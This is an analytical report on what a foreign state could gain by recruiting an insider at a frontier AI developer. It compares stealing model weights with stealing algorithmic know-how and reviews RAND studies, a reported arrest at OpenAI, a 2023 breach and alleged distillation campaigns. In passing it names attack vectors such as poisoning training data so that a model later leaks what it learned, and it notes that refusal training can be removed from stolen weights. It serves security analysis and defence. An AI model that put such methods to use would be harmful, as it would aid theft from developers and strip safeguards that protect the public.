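# What a State-Recruited Insider at a Frontier AI Developer Could Deliver

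## What a frontier AI lab holds, and who counts as a recruited insider

Frontier AI developers, or labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A foreign state that wants what such a company has can use the company's products and copy what they do, hire its staff away, enter its computers remotely without inside help (a cyber intrusion), or recruit someone who already works there. How much that person could deliver depends on what the company holds and in what form, because a file on a guarded server, a design document and an idea in a researcher's head have to be taken out in different ways.

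### How developers make a model, and what each stage leaves behind

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made up of a very large number of simple processing units, arranged in layers and connected to one another. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which training adjusts until the network produces useful output. Anyone who holds the full set of weights can run the model.

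The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes the stages of building a model, starting with data. Teams gather text, images and other material from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a form that a model can learn from. This produces a dataset, filtering code and many decisions about what to keep. The raw material is often public or for sale, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a US policy research organization, so the decisions may well be the more distinctive asset.

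The developer next pretrains the network by running billions or trillions of examples through it for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but does not yet do any particular job well. After this stage, the developer holds the first usable weights, the training code, the settings of the run, and records of failed experiments.

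Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones, as judged by people or automatic checks. This stage needs less computing power than pretraining but a great deal of labor. It produces the finished weights, the training examples, the scoring methods and many test results. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from size alone. If so, more of a lab's lead now comes from its methods.

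For deployment, the developer combines the model with a chat interface, safety filters and software that lets it plan and use tools, then offers the product to the public or to business customers. Those customers expect it to be available at all hours, which limits how far the developer can isolate the weights. Deployment leaves the developer with code that makes the model cheap to run and a record of how people use it and where it fails.

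### Weights, insights and plans

The weights are the most concentrated of these holdings. RAND describes them as the culmination of all the computing power, data and improvements in method that went into the model. Someone who has the weights can run the model without assembling those inputs, and needs only enough computing power to run it and its architecture (the arrangement of layers and connections fixed before training), which it may be possible to infer from the weights. According to RAND's 2024 figures, training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Frontier weights also take up terabytes of storage, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice.

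Algorithmic insights are much harder to define. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines them as the novel techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. They include better architectures and data strategies, post-training methods, and ways to make a finished model run faster or perform better. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. An insight can be a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain or a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, and its size is a poor guide to its value. The transformer, the architecture behind most of today's leading models, is compact enough that experts at the RAND workshop thought an idea of that kind could leak through an overheard phone call.

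The same insight also tends to exist in several places. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that the company holds as code, as internal documentation and as knowledge in its developers' heads. Securing the code does not protect the other two. RAND similarly wrote in 2024 that an architecture contains so little information that it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

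Know-how is the broader term for everything needed to build such models. It includes the insights and the engineering practice and judgment around them, such as which settings to try first or how to tell early that a training run is going wrong. Part of it is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not written down and often cannot.

A lab's research direction is a separate holding that covers what the lab is working on, what it has tried and dropped, and what it plans next. Plans and abandoned experiments fit badly under a definition built around techniques that improve a system, yet a rival would value knowing that an expensive idea had already failed. Research direction also depends less on computer access than any other holding, because a person can learn it by sitting in the right meetings. People who study AI security disagree about whether a state should want the weights more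 than the know-how.

### Who counts as a recruit

A state-recruited insider, or recruit, is an employee or contractor with legitimate access who secretly works for a foreign state, whether by choice, for pay or under pressure. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' list of human intelligence methods includes bribery, extortion, seduction and candidate placement, in which the adversary gets its own person hired. So a recruit may start working for the state after years in the job or already be working for it when hired. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists deceptive remote-hiring schemes alongside insider recruitment as ways of acquiring AI technology.

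An insider is a recruit if they have a secret relationship with the state, regardless of nationality. The large labs employ many foreign nationals, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, and some Trump administration officials call the employment of Chinese nationals a national security vulnerability. But foreign researchers are recruits only if they have such a relationship, and a native-born engineer can also answer to a foreign service.

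An employee can also steal for private gain. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, cites the charges against Linwei Ding, a Google employee accused of taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China. He has since been convicted. Such a thief may hope for a government's favor, and a government may benefit from the theft. But he decides for himself what to take and when to stop, whereas a recruit has a handler who can ask for more.

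Some employees give information away through careless talk. Participants in the RAND workshop worried a good deal about casual conversations, conference presentations and social occasions. Foreign services can also deliberately draw information out of such people, a practice known as elicitation. Mint reports that in one scenario from OpenAI's staff training, a stranger with a child befriends an employee at a playground and slips questions about work into the small talk. That employee is a target but has not been recruited. The difference matters for estimating value, because a recruit can look for specific information, while a careless talker reveals only what happens to come up.

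Researchers often move between labs and take their skills with them, mostly lawfully. Companies sometimes allege that they took files too, and Mint mentions litigation between OpenAI and Apple over such claims. Someone who leaves openly can tell a new employer what he knew on his last day, but that knowledge becomes outdated, while a recruit who keeps the job can also report on new work.

Any insider could also sabotage a model or plant hidden behavior in it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) covers those attacks at length. The question here is what information and access a recruit could hand over.

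### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND sorts attackers into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. It introduced the scale in 2024 for the theft of weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same scale for the theft of insights. The figures below are upper limits, so an operation belongs at a level if it is roughly as capable as the team described, or less capable.

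| Level | Typical operation | Team | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Several months | Up to $1 million |
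| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people across several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion |

State intelligence services are at OC4 and OC5. OC4 operations are routine for them, and RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 a year. OC3 includes both insiders, such as a researcher with a grudge, and criminal hacking groups, such as a crew of ten professionals. They share a level because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

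A recruit does not fit neatly into that row. The insider RAND has in mind there has little beyond access, and must work out alone what is worth taking and then find someone who can use it. A recruit has the same access, but is backed by a state service, which on RAND's definition brings money, legal cover and people experienced in human intelligence. The service may also be able to consult engineers at home who know exactly which problem they are stuck on and can send questions back to the recruit. Preparing for a disgruntled employee, which is roughly what RAND's third security level requires, therefore does not prepare a company for a recruit.

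RAND formally allows for the combination by making its levels cumulative, so OC4 by definition includes whatever OC3 can do, including the use of insiders. This is sensible for planning defenses, but the scale doesn't show how much of what a state steals would come from the insider and how much from outside hackers. The levels also measure what an attacker can do, not what the stolen material is worth afterwards. RAND presents them as thresholds along a continuum.

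### What is on the public record

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Neither leak is known to have been the work of a state.

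No confirmed theft of frontier weights appears to have become public since, up to early November 2026, though two events could be mistaken for such a theft. In September, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based firms of industrial-scale distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies some of the abilities of Claude, GPT or Gemini without taking their weights. In October, criminals twice broke into Fireworks, which sells AI infrastructure and is not a frontier developer. They took billing information, datasets and "other AI-related data", according to Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), which does not mention model weights.

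This clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft of weights by a competent intelligence service might also stay secret.

The closest thing to a public case of a recruit at a frontier lab dates from October 2026, when the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room. The Straits Times' *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI engineer over covert recording device, DOJ says* adds that he had worked at the company since July 2025. OpenAI said it had evidence that he planned to place more recorders, but no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. If the allegation is true, he sought executives'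 conversations about research direction and company plans, and entered a room that, according to the complaint, his job gave him no authority to use.

Whether a state was involved is unknown. As of 18 October the US government had not said whether he acted alone or for a foreign government, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026). The complaint does not explain why he might have wanted the recordings, according to the Associated Press report in The Times of Israel, *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The only charge concerned intercepting oral communications. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and stressed that prosecutors had not accused him of stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

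A former AI researcher turned whistleblower has suggested that Chinese spies had infiltrated OpenAI and Anthropic, but he offered no evidence, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*. There is no public proof so far that any state has run a recruit inside a frontier lab, so estimates of what one could deliver must be based on how labs grant access and on the record of spies in other industries.

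## Two views of the prize: model weights or know-how

A recruit's value to a foreign state depends on whether the state most wants the lab's model weights or its know-how. Some security researchers put the weights first, because a single file holds the result of everything the lab spent and works as soon as somebody runs it. Others put know-how first, because it also helps its holder build the next model. A state that wants the weights needs an insider who can reach them or help hackers do so, while a state that wants know-how needs an insider who understands it.

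The two groups overlap. Sella Nevo led the work behind RAND (2024), the report on weights, and co-wrote Brass-Gershovich et al. (2026), the report on insights. Neither group denies that the other asset matters. They differ mostly over what a thief could do with each asset and how hard each is to protect.

### The case for weights

In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo argues that a thief who gets the weights skips at least hundreds of millions of dollars of spending, and probably a lot more counting the talent and infrastructure that training budgets leave out. He calls the few things still needed to run the model "fairly small potatoes".

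RAND's estimate of running costs supports him. At half a cent per thousand tokens, a thief could generate a trillion tokens for $5 million, a small fraction of what training GPT-4 reportedly cost. But the estimate assumes the thief can get enough chips, which may be harder for a state under export controls than for an American company.

A lab that sells access to its model can watch for misuse, but it can't monitor a stolen copy running on someone else's machines. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this with a little more training. Nevo says the field learned this from the leak of Meta's Llama model in 2023.

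Rodriguez raised the objection that the next generation of models soon overtakes a stolen one. Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on the thief's purpose, because a model that can help someone do something terrible stays dangerous however good its successors are. He accepts that obsolescence matters for countries competing over economic strength, but he thinks a theft might still put a country years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. He gives no calculation, and the gain depends on how far behind the country was. A state whose own developers trail the frontier by six months can gain only about six months from one stolen model. His best argument, about misuse, therefore fits a terrorist group or a rogue state better than a major power with a strong AI industry.

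RAND also started with weights because it thought a lab had a better chance of protecting them. Many people need to know the details of an architecture, including researchers looking for improvements and engineers making the model cheaper to run, whereas most work with weights doesn't require anyone to read the whole file. The decision to write about weights is therefore weaker evidence of their value than it looks. RAND also said that architecture, training data and source code matter but fell outside the scope of its report.

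### The insider as a route to the file

People who consider the weights the main prize see an insider mainly as a way to get them. In both publicly known leaks of model weights, someone with legitimate access seems to have been the source. As Nevo understands it, one person who had the Llama weights published them. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an "overenthusiastic employee" of a customer. Neither company was guarding its model closely. Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway.

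RAND interviewed 32 experts for its report, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, six national security officials and two specialists in insider threats. They disagreed about a good deal, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and deserved a serious defensive effort. RAND's second security level, which is mostly good industry practice, does not cover insiders, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks for a lab at that level.

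Nevo gives the example of a chief executive who lets 50 employees read the full weights file and is 98 percent confident that each of them would never steal it. The chance that none of them leaks it is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 percent, so the chance of a leak is almost two in three. Nevo doubts that any chief executive has 50 employees who deserve that much confidence. He says foreign intelligence services seldom ask people to betray their values outright, and are more likely to tell an employee who believes in open AI that he would be helping to open it up.

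The 98 percent is an illustration, and nobody has measured it. The calculation also treats each person's choice as independent, sets no time limit, and counts every kind of leak, including those unrelated to a state. A foreign service would still have to find the one willing person, and Nevo calls this a numbers game, since no organization can get to everyone. The arithmetic does show how much a short access list helps. On the same assumptions, ten people with access would give about an 18 percent chance of a leak, and five about 10 percent.

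This is why RAND's third security level cuts the number of people with access to the weights and has the rest work through software that makes copying harder. Nevo would like labs to make it impossible for any one person or small group to take the weights. A recruit at such a lab would be much less useful as a thief but could still help, because stealing weights usually takes several steps and an insider may make one of them easier. RAND's scoring of attack methods allows for this by counting an attack as successful if it directly advances the thief toward the weights, even if other attacks are needed to get them.

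### The case for know-how

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, made an early public case for know-how in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript released on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter 2024, *AI Timelines and National Security*). In its security chapter, "Lock Down the Labs," he complains that labs compare their security with that of "random tech startups" when they should compare it with that of national defense projects. He grants that a theft of GPT-4's weights would not matter much. In his view, the weights that matter are those of a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do knowledge work at or above the human level.

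Aschenbrenner argues that labs do not have a few years to prepare, because they are already developing the algorithmic secrets behind AGI. A spy could steal those secrets before any AGI weights exist, so guarding them is more urgent for now than guarding the weights. He still expects the weights to be decisive once they exist, and argues that safety work in the United States would be mostly irrelevant if another actor stole them.

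The argument depends heavily on his timeline. He expected AGI by about 2027, and Kannegieter objected that this rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. A recruit who passes on the methods labs are working on today gives away something enormously valuable if AGI arrives soon and grows out of those methods. If AGI arrives much later, or by a different route, most of what the recruit passes on will be out of date by then, after helping with a few ordinary generations of models.

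Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that certain insights are, in some respects, more valuable strategically than any single model, and their argument does not depend on AGI. Stolen weights give the thief a capability he can deploy immediately, but they let him use only one particular model. Insights such as a better architecture or a new way of curating data provide what the paper calls a "generative advantage", because they can improve one model after another and the thief can adapt them to his own chips and software. Insights of this kind amount to "the capacity to build frontier AI".

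They add, however, that a stolen training recipe is worth having only if the recipient has enough computing power, data and engineering talent to carry it out. A recipient without these might sell the recipe, or use part of it to close a particular gap. So the value of the same insight varies far more from one state to another than the value of the same weights.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use China's DeepSeek to illustrate how far good methods can stretch scarce computing power. Public reports suggested that its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after using roughly a tenth of the compute and budget. The researchers credit this partly to algorithmic innovations, including distillation. They note that the $5.6 million DeepSeek reported covered only the final training run, not the earlier research and experiments, and that analysts put the company's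 total hardware spending at well over $500 million. The example therefore shows what good methods achieved at a company that also had a lot of hardware. The researchers do not suggest that DeepSeek had a recruited insider anywhere.

The two kinds of theft also differ less than the terms suggest. Some know-how is useful almost at once. Techniques for fine-tuning a finished model, or for adding software that helps it plan and use tools, take few resources to apply, and a small team can use them to get more out of a publicly available model. A state with good open models at home would not have to wait for the next generation of models to benefit. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the innovations that went into them, so the thief may learn a little about how to build the next model.

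Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list several properties that determine what an insight is worth to a thief and how he might get it. An insight is worth more if it carries over easily to other models and hardware, and if rivals take longer to discover or surpass it. Some advantages last only weeks and others might last years. It also matters whether outsiders can see the insight at work. Anyone who used the first reasoning models could tell roughly what the idea was, whereas a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace in the product. A recruit matters most for insights that outsiders can't see, because a rival cannot find them by studying what the lab sells.

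On this view, the insider carries some of the asset himself as well as being a route to it. The paper says labs need insider-threat programs because "a single knowledgeable employee can constitute a complete vector for insight theft". One employee's knowledge would not be enough to steal a well-guarded file of weights.

Even so, they say a company could reasonably protect its weights against a state's standard operations, and its insights only against opportunistic professionals, if it judged that adversaries were more likely to go after the weights.

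### What the 2026 study measured

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their framework on the judgment of 20 experts, a scan of the literature and their own experience. Ten of the experts met for a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten took part remotely. Two weeks before the workshop, the team sent the experts worksheets on how feasible each method of attack was and how well various defenses would work. The experts answered on a yes-or-no scale, and the team combined the answers into scores from one to five. It then compared the perceived strength of attackers with that of defenses, and adjusted its recommended security levels where the two did not match. Eight experts also gave 45-minute interviews.

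The resulting catalog has 44 attack vectors, or methods of obtaining insights, in nine categories. The team carried 38 of them over from the work on weights and added six that apply specifically to insights:

- drawing information out of employees in conversation
- learning from former employees
- watching or listening from outside a building
- placing cameras or microphones inside it
- looking over someone's shoulder
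- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks what it has learned

The first five exploit what people say, display or remember, and would be of little use for stealing a file of several terabytes. Prosecutors in the October 2026 case at OpenAI also allege the use of hidden microphones in meeting rooms.

Workshop participants consistently named human intelligence as the highest-priority threat. This is the best evidence in either RAND study for taking recruits seriously, but the category covers more than recruitment, and the workshop study's explanation of the result stresses careless talk. The experts also rated attacks through the open-source software that labs depend on as highly feasible for attackers at every level. They could therefore rank human intelligence first without believing that a recruit would deliver more than a hacker.

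The makeup of the panel probably had some influence too. Three of the 20 participants specialized in human intelligence attacks, and most of the others worked in some branch of security. Only one was an AI researcher and one an AI safety specialist. The 32 experts in RAND's 2024 study disagreed widely about how feasible human intelligence attacks were, although they agreed that insiders in general were a serious risk. Some of the change must come from the asset, since it is easier to pass on an idea in conversation than to take a large file out of a building, but the panels are too small and too different to show how much.

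The experts in the 2026 study agreed overwhelmingly that insiders and human intelligence operations are primary risks, and that labs should invest in vetting, monitoring and careful handling of departures. They also strongly agreed on compartmentalization, or limiting each person to the information their own work requires. Some participants with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with an intelligence background considered them essential against a state. Measures that slow research down were the most controversial. Neither side denied that the burden was heavy, but they disagreed about whether the protection justified it in a given company.

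Brass-Gershovich and colleagues did not ask the panel how much a stolen insight is worth. They decided not to quantify the harm from particular thefts, and left each organization to judge which of its insights are sensitive. The generative advantage is therefore their own argument, and the experts' ratings do not test it. The study provides fairly good evidence that know-how is hard to protect from the people who have it, but much less evidence that know-how is worth more than the weights.

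### What a recruit could reach under stricter rules

Both papers argue that a lab's own arrangements largely determine what an insider can take. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this for know-how with an invented company, FrontierOrg, where one team has found a training recipe that reaches a given level of capability with much less computing power than competitors need. Dr. Chen works on another team, which chooses training data, and wants to know how the recipe depends on the data.

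With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can see. At the first security level, the company's systems are better organized, but any employee can still open the recipe, including Dr. Chen. From the second level up, she gets only a summary, because she does not need the rest. At the third level, the company removes the recipe's techniques from that summary and logs the transfer, and a monitoring system flags an unusual exchange between two teams. The fourth level adds separate encryption for each team's data. At the fifth level, she does not know who works on the recipe.

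If Dr. Chen were a recruit, she could deliver the entire recipe under the loosest rules and a description of its general behavior under the stricter ones. In every case she could deliver what her own team knows. The paper also warns that even at the fourth level, a lab would find it difficult to detect an operative placed by a state. Compartmentalization limits how much each recruit can take, so a state that wants the entire recipe has to recruit in several teams, which costs more and gives the lab more chances to notice.

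In the story, the recipe is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in saved computing costs. Neither of the two RAND studies gives a comparable estimate for a real stolen insight.

### A worked example: human feedback

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer one real technique to show what each kind of theft would give. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a way of training a model on people's preferences. The developer has the model write several answers to the same request and asks people which they prefer. It then trains a second network, the reward model, to give every answer a score r, chosen so that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B comes out as

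e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The higher-scoring answer is more likely to win, and answers with equal scores each win half the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the original model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For language models, developers usually begin by training on good example answers.

A state that had obtained the core of this method before its inventors published it would not have had a working model. To use the method, it would have needed a language model worth improving, people to compare answers, and engineers who could keep the training stable, which depends a good deal on the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm. With all of that in place, it could have applied the method to every language model it trained from then on, making each far more usable. According to the paper, this advantage compounds over successive generations.

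If the state had stolen the weights of a finished model that OpenAI had trained this way, such as one of the InstructGPT models it described in 2022, it would have had a model that followed instructions from the first day. It could have used the model, altered it, and trained other models on its outputs. It would not have had the human comparisons, the training code or the engineers' experience. The next model the state built itself would therefore have lacked the benefits of this training, except for whatever distillation could pass on.

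The two thefts also call for different recruits. A researcher on the team could have explained the core idea in one conversation. Stealing the weights would have required someone with permission to read a very large file and a way to move it. Even a recruit with no technical access could have reported that a rival lab was putting serious effort into human feedback, and the state would then have known where to look.

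The real dates weaken the example a little. The researchers published the core method in 2017, and the work that made it famous on large language models came five years later. A spy who stole the idea in 2016 would have gained his state very little, because the theft would have put it only about a year ahead, and the models that later made the method so valuable did not yet exist. The example works only if the lab keeps the method secret while it can also use it, which is presumably the intended case. The dates also suggest that the theft gives an advantage only until others publish or rediscover the method, however many generations of models can use it.

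### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about how many people could deliver each prize. Those who see weights as the prize assume that a lab can limit the ability to copy the file to a few people, so a state must recruit one of them. Those who favor know-how assume that many employees need valuable knowledge to do their work. If so, a state has many more possible recruits, but each may know only part of it.

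The two sides also make different assumptions about what one person can take. Some insights can be explained in a conversation, while others are spread across a large codebase. How much a recruit can take without copying files depends on which kind gives a lab most of its lead, and on whether engineers elsewhere could make it work from a description.

Model weights lose value as better models appear. Insights can outlast any one model, but they also lose value as rivals publish, rediscover and improve on them. Algorithms have been advancing so fast that an insight that was very valuable last year may now be common knowledge. A recruit who stays in place can keep supplying new insights, so whether a series of smaller deliveries of know-how is worth more than one large delivery of weights depends on how long the recruit can continue.

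Past cases could help settle this, but those Nevo discusses with Rodriguez and Harris are a poor match. Ana Montes, a US intelligence analyst, passed information to Cuba from 1985 to 2001, including the identities of undercover officers. Kim Philby, whom the Soviets recruited as a student, rose high in British intelligence. Both delivered government secrets that were useful as soon as their handlers read them. A stolen engineering method is useful only after somebody has made it work, so recruits who took technology are a better comparison.

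The state would also lose different things if its insider were caught. The lab cannot get stolen weights back, and arresting the thief does not make the copy less useful. A source of know-how is valuable largely because he stays at the lab, so his arrest ends the supply. Nevo says there is a lot of evidence that some of the people around a compromised employee usually suspect something, and that much depends on whether they report it. A recruit who has to keep delivering for years gives his colleagues many more chances to notice and report him than one who steals a single file.

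## The view that a recruit adds little to hacking, copying and hiring

A state can learn from a frontier lab without recruiting an employee. It can hack the lab, let its companies train models on the answers of the lab's products (distillation), read the field's published research, and hire former employees. Most of these channels cost little, and some are legal. Skeptics of recruitment can argue that the channels already supply most of what a foreign AI industry could use, and that a recruit is worth only what he adds to them. Researchers and officials have mostly made parts of this argument separately, when writing about hacking, distillation or talent.

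Put as a sum, the view is a subtraction:

value of the recruit = (yield of all channels with him) − (yield of the same channels without him)

Suppose a country's developers are six months behind. Hacking, copying and hiring would close four of those months, and adding a recruit would close five. The recruit then adds only one month, even if he could have closed three by himself. But a recruit may also add more in combination with other methods than he would deliver alone, for example if hackers have copied thousands of documents and he can tell them which ten matter.

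### Remote intrusion

The skeptics' best example is a breach at OpenAI in early 2023. According to a New York Times report carried in The Star, *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a hacker got into the company's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from an online forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker did not get into the systems where OpenAI houses and builds its models.

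OpenAI executives told staff about the hack in April 2023 but did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They believed he was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep the Chinese government and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

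So one outsider, apparently without a state behind him, obtained the kind of material people usually expect from a spy. This weakens the idea that hackers can't get know-how because it is in people's heads, since researchers write a lot of it down for one another. But the hacker could read only what employees had chosen to post, and the two people who described the breach to the Times did not say how detailed those posts were. Nobody has shown that the material helped anyone build a model.

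Few publicly known cases are comparable to this one, since the October 2026 break-ins at Fireworks did not hit a frontier developer. The OpenAI breach was not reported in the news for more than a year, so there may be others that are not yet public.

A state could probably do at least as well as the 2023 hacker. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted judged that even an amateur could get at a lab's insights by using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems or tricking employees. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that China-related hacking activity rose 150 percent in 2024. It adds that some experts think today's commercial products cannot defend internet-connected systems against a nation state.

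Some people who believe that recruits are already in place also make claims that suggest the recruits add little. Jacob Coxon spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and Anthropic before he resigned in September 2026. According to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*, he has said he is 90 percent sure that Chinese spies work at both companies. In the same interview he said that China could hack the labs at any moment, so an American lead gave little advantage. If he is right about the hacking, the spies may hardly matter. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called Coxon's claims irresponsible.

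### Distillation through public access

A developer can also distill a lab's model by putting questions to the public product. In the strict technical form of distillation, the new model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that the older one (the teacher) gives to every possible next token. If p(x) is the teacher's probability for a token x and q(x) is the student's, training makes this quantity as small as possible, adding up over the whole vocabulary:

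−Σ p(x) log q(x)

A customer of Claude or GPT sees the tokens the model picked but not the full set of probabilities behind them. A copier can only train his own model to give those tokens a higher probability, so he gets much less information per token. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that strict distillation, which uses the full probabilities, is therefore impossible through a public product. He prefers to call what the copiers do training on synthetic data. Someone who had stolen the weights could use the strict form.

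Distillation is often legitimate. Toner (2026) told a Senate panel that Google distills its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics routinely use the method in research. The dispute is about companies that do it covertly, on a very large scale and against the terms of service.

American complaints go back to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek pulling large volumes of data through OpenAI's programming interface, according to Just Security. In a February 2026 memo, quoted in Mahmood's (2026) testimony to a House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to take American capabilities. The same month, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and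 preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). By September, Anthropic was attributing campaigns to seven labs, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The published figures cover different periods and do not support a ranking.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | More than 151 million, May to July |
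| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | More than 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | More than 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | – | More than 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | More than 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

US officials made the same charge. A White House memo accused entities mainly based in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", and the Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In the joint advisory of September 8, the NSA, FBI and CISA alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness, according to Defense One's *China is trying to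 steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", and that Beijing warned of countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

On September 30, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign that began in July and involved more than 15,000 users. It linked a core group of them to Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot has previously denied developing its models through distillation. In October, anonymous sources claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models, but neither company had confirmed this.

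These accusations come from interested parties. In its February post, Anthropic also argued for export controls, which it has long supported. It says it identified the labs through internet addresses, account metadata and shared payment methods, and in DeepSeek's case traced accounts to specific researchers. But no independent party has published the server logs. Two rival companies and three agencies agree, which makes large-scale copying likely, though the agencies probably relied partly on what the companies told them.

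If the accusations are broadly true, they considerably strengthen the skeptics' case. They would mean that Chinese developers got millions of answers from the best American models without an insider, and that the usual penalty was losing an account.

### What distillation transfers

In assessing the February volumes, Lambert thought 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, he estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax took 150 to 400 billion tokens, with MiniMax taking most of them. By comparison, the team behind the open model Olmo 3 used 20 billion tokens of worked examples at one stage of post-training. Lambert thought the larger amount could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training, but he did not consider it a crucial factor in the Chinese labs' abilities.

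The later allegations involve much larger volumes. On Lambert's assumption, the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. His February judgment does not necessarily apply at that scale, although he also warned that quantity is a crude measure, because a good teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines how far methods such as distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could help companies with a tenth of a frontier lab's computing power. DeepSeek's R1 model scored 71.5 percent on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. Of the smaller models distilled from it, the largest scored 62.1 percent and the smallest 33.8 percent. The article's author tentatively estimates that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it.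 He calls the evidence patchy and notes that distilled models may do better on the benchmarks they trained for than on other work.

In a later note, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says distillation helps mainly in supervised fine-tuning, an early stage at which a model learns from worked examples. A frontier model's answers can give a lab a quick start there, especially in a field new to it. The lab must then filter more data and train the model with extensive reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another company's model cannot generate for it. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning accounts for more of a model's final performance.

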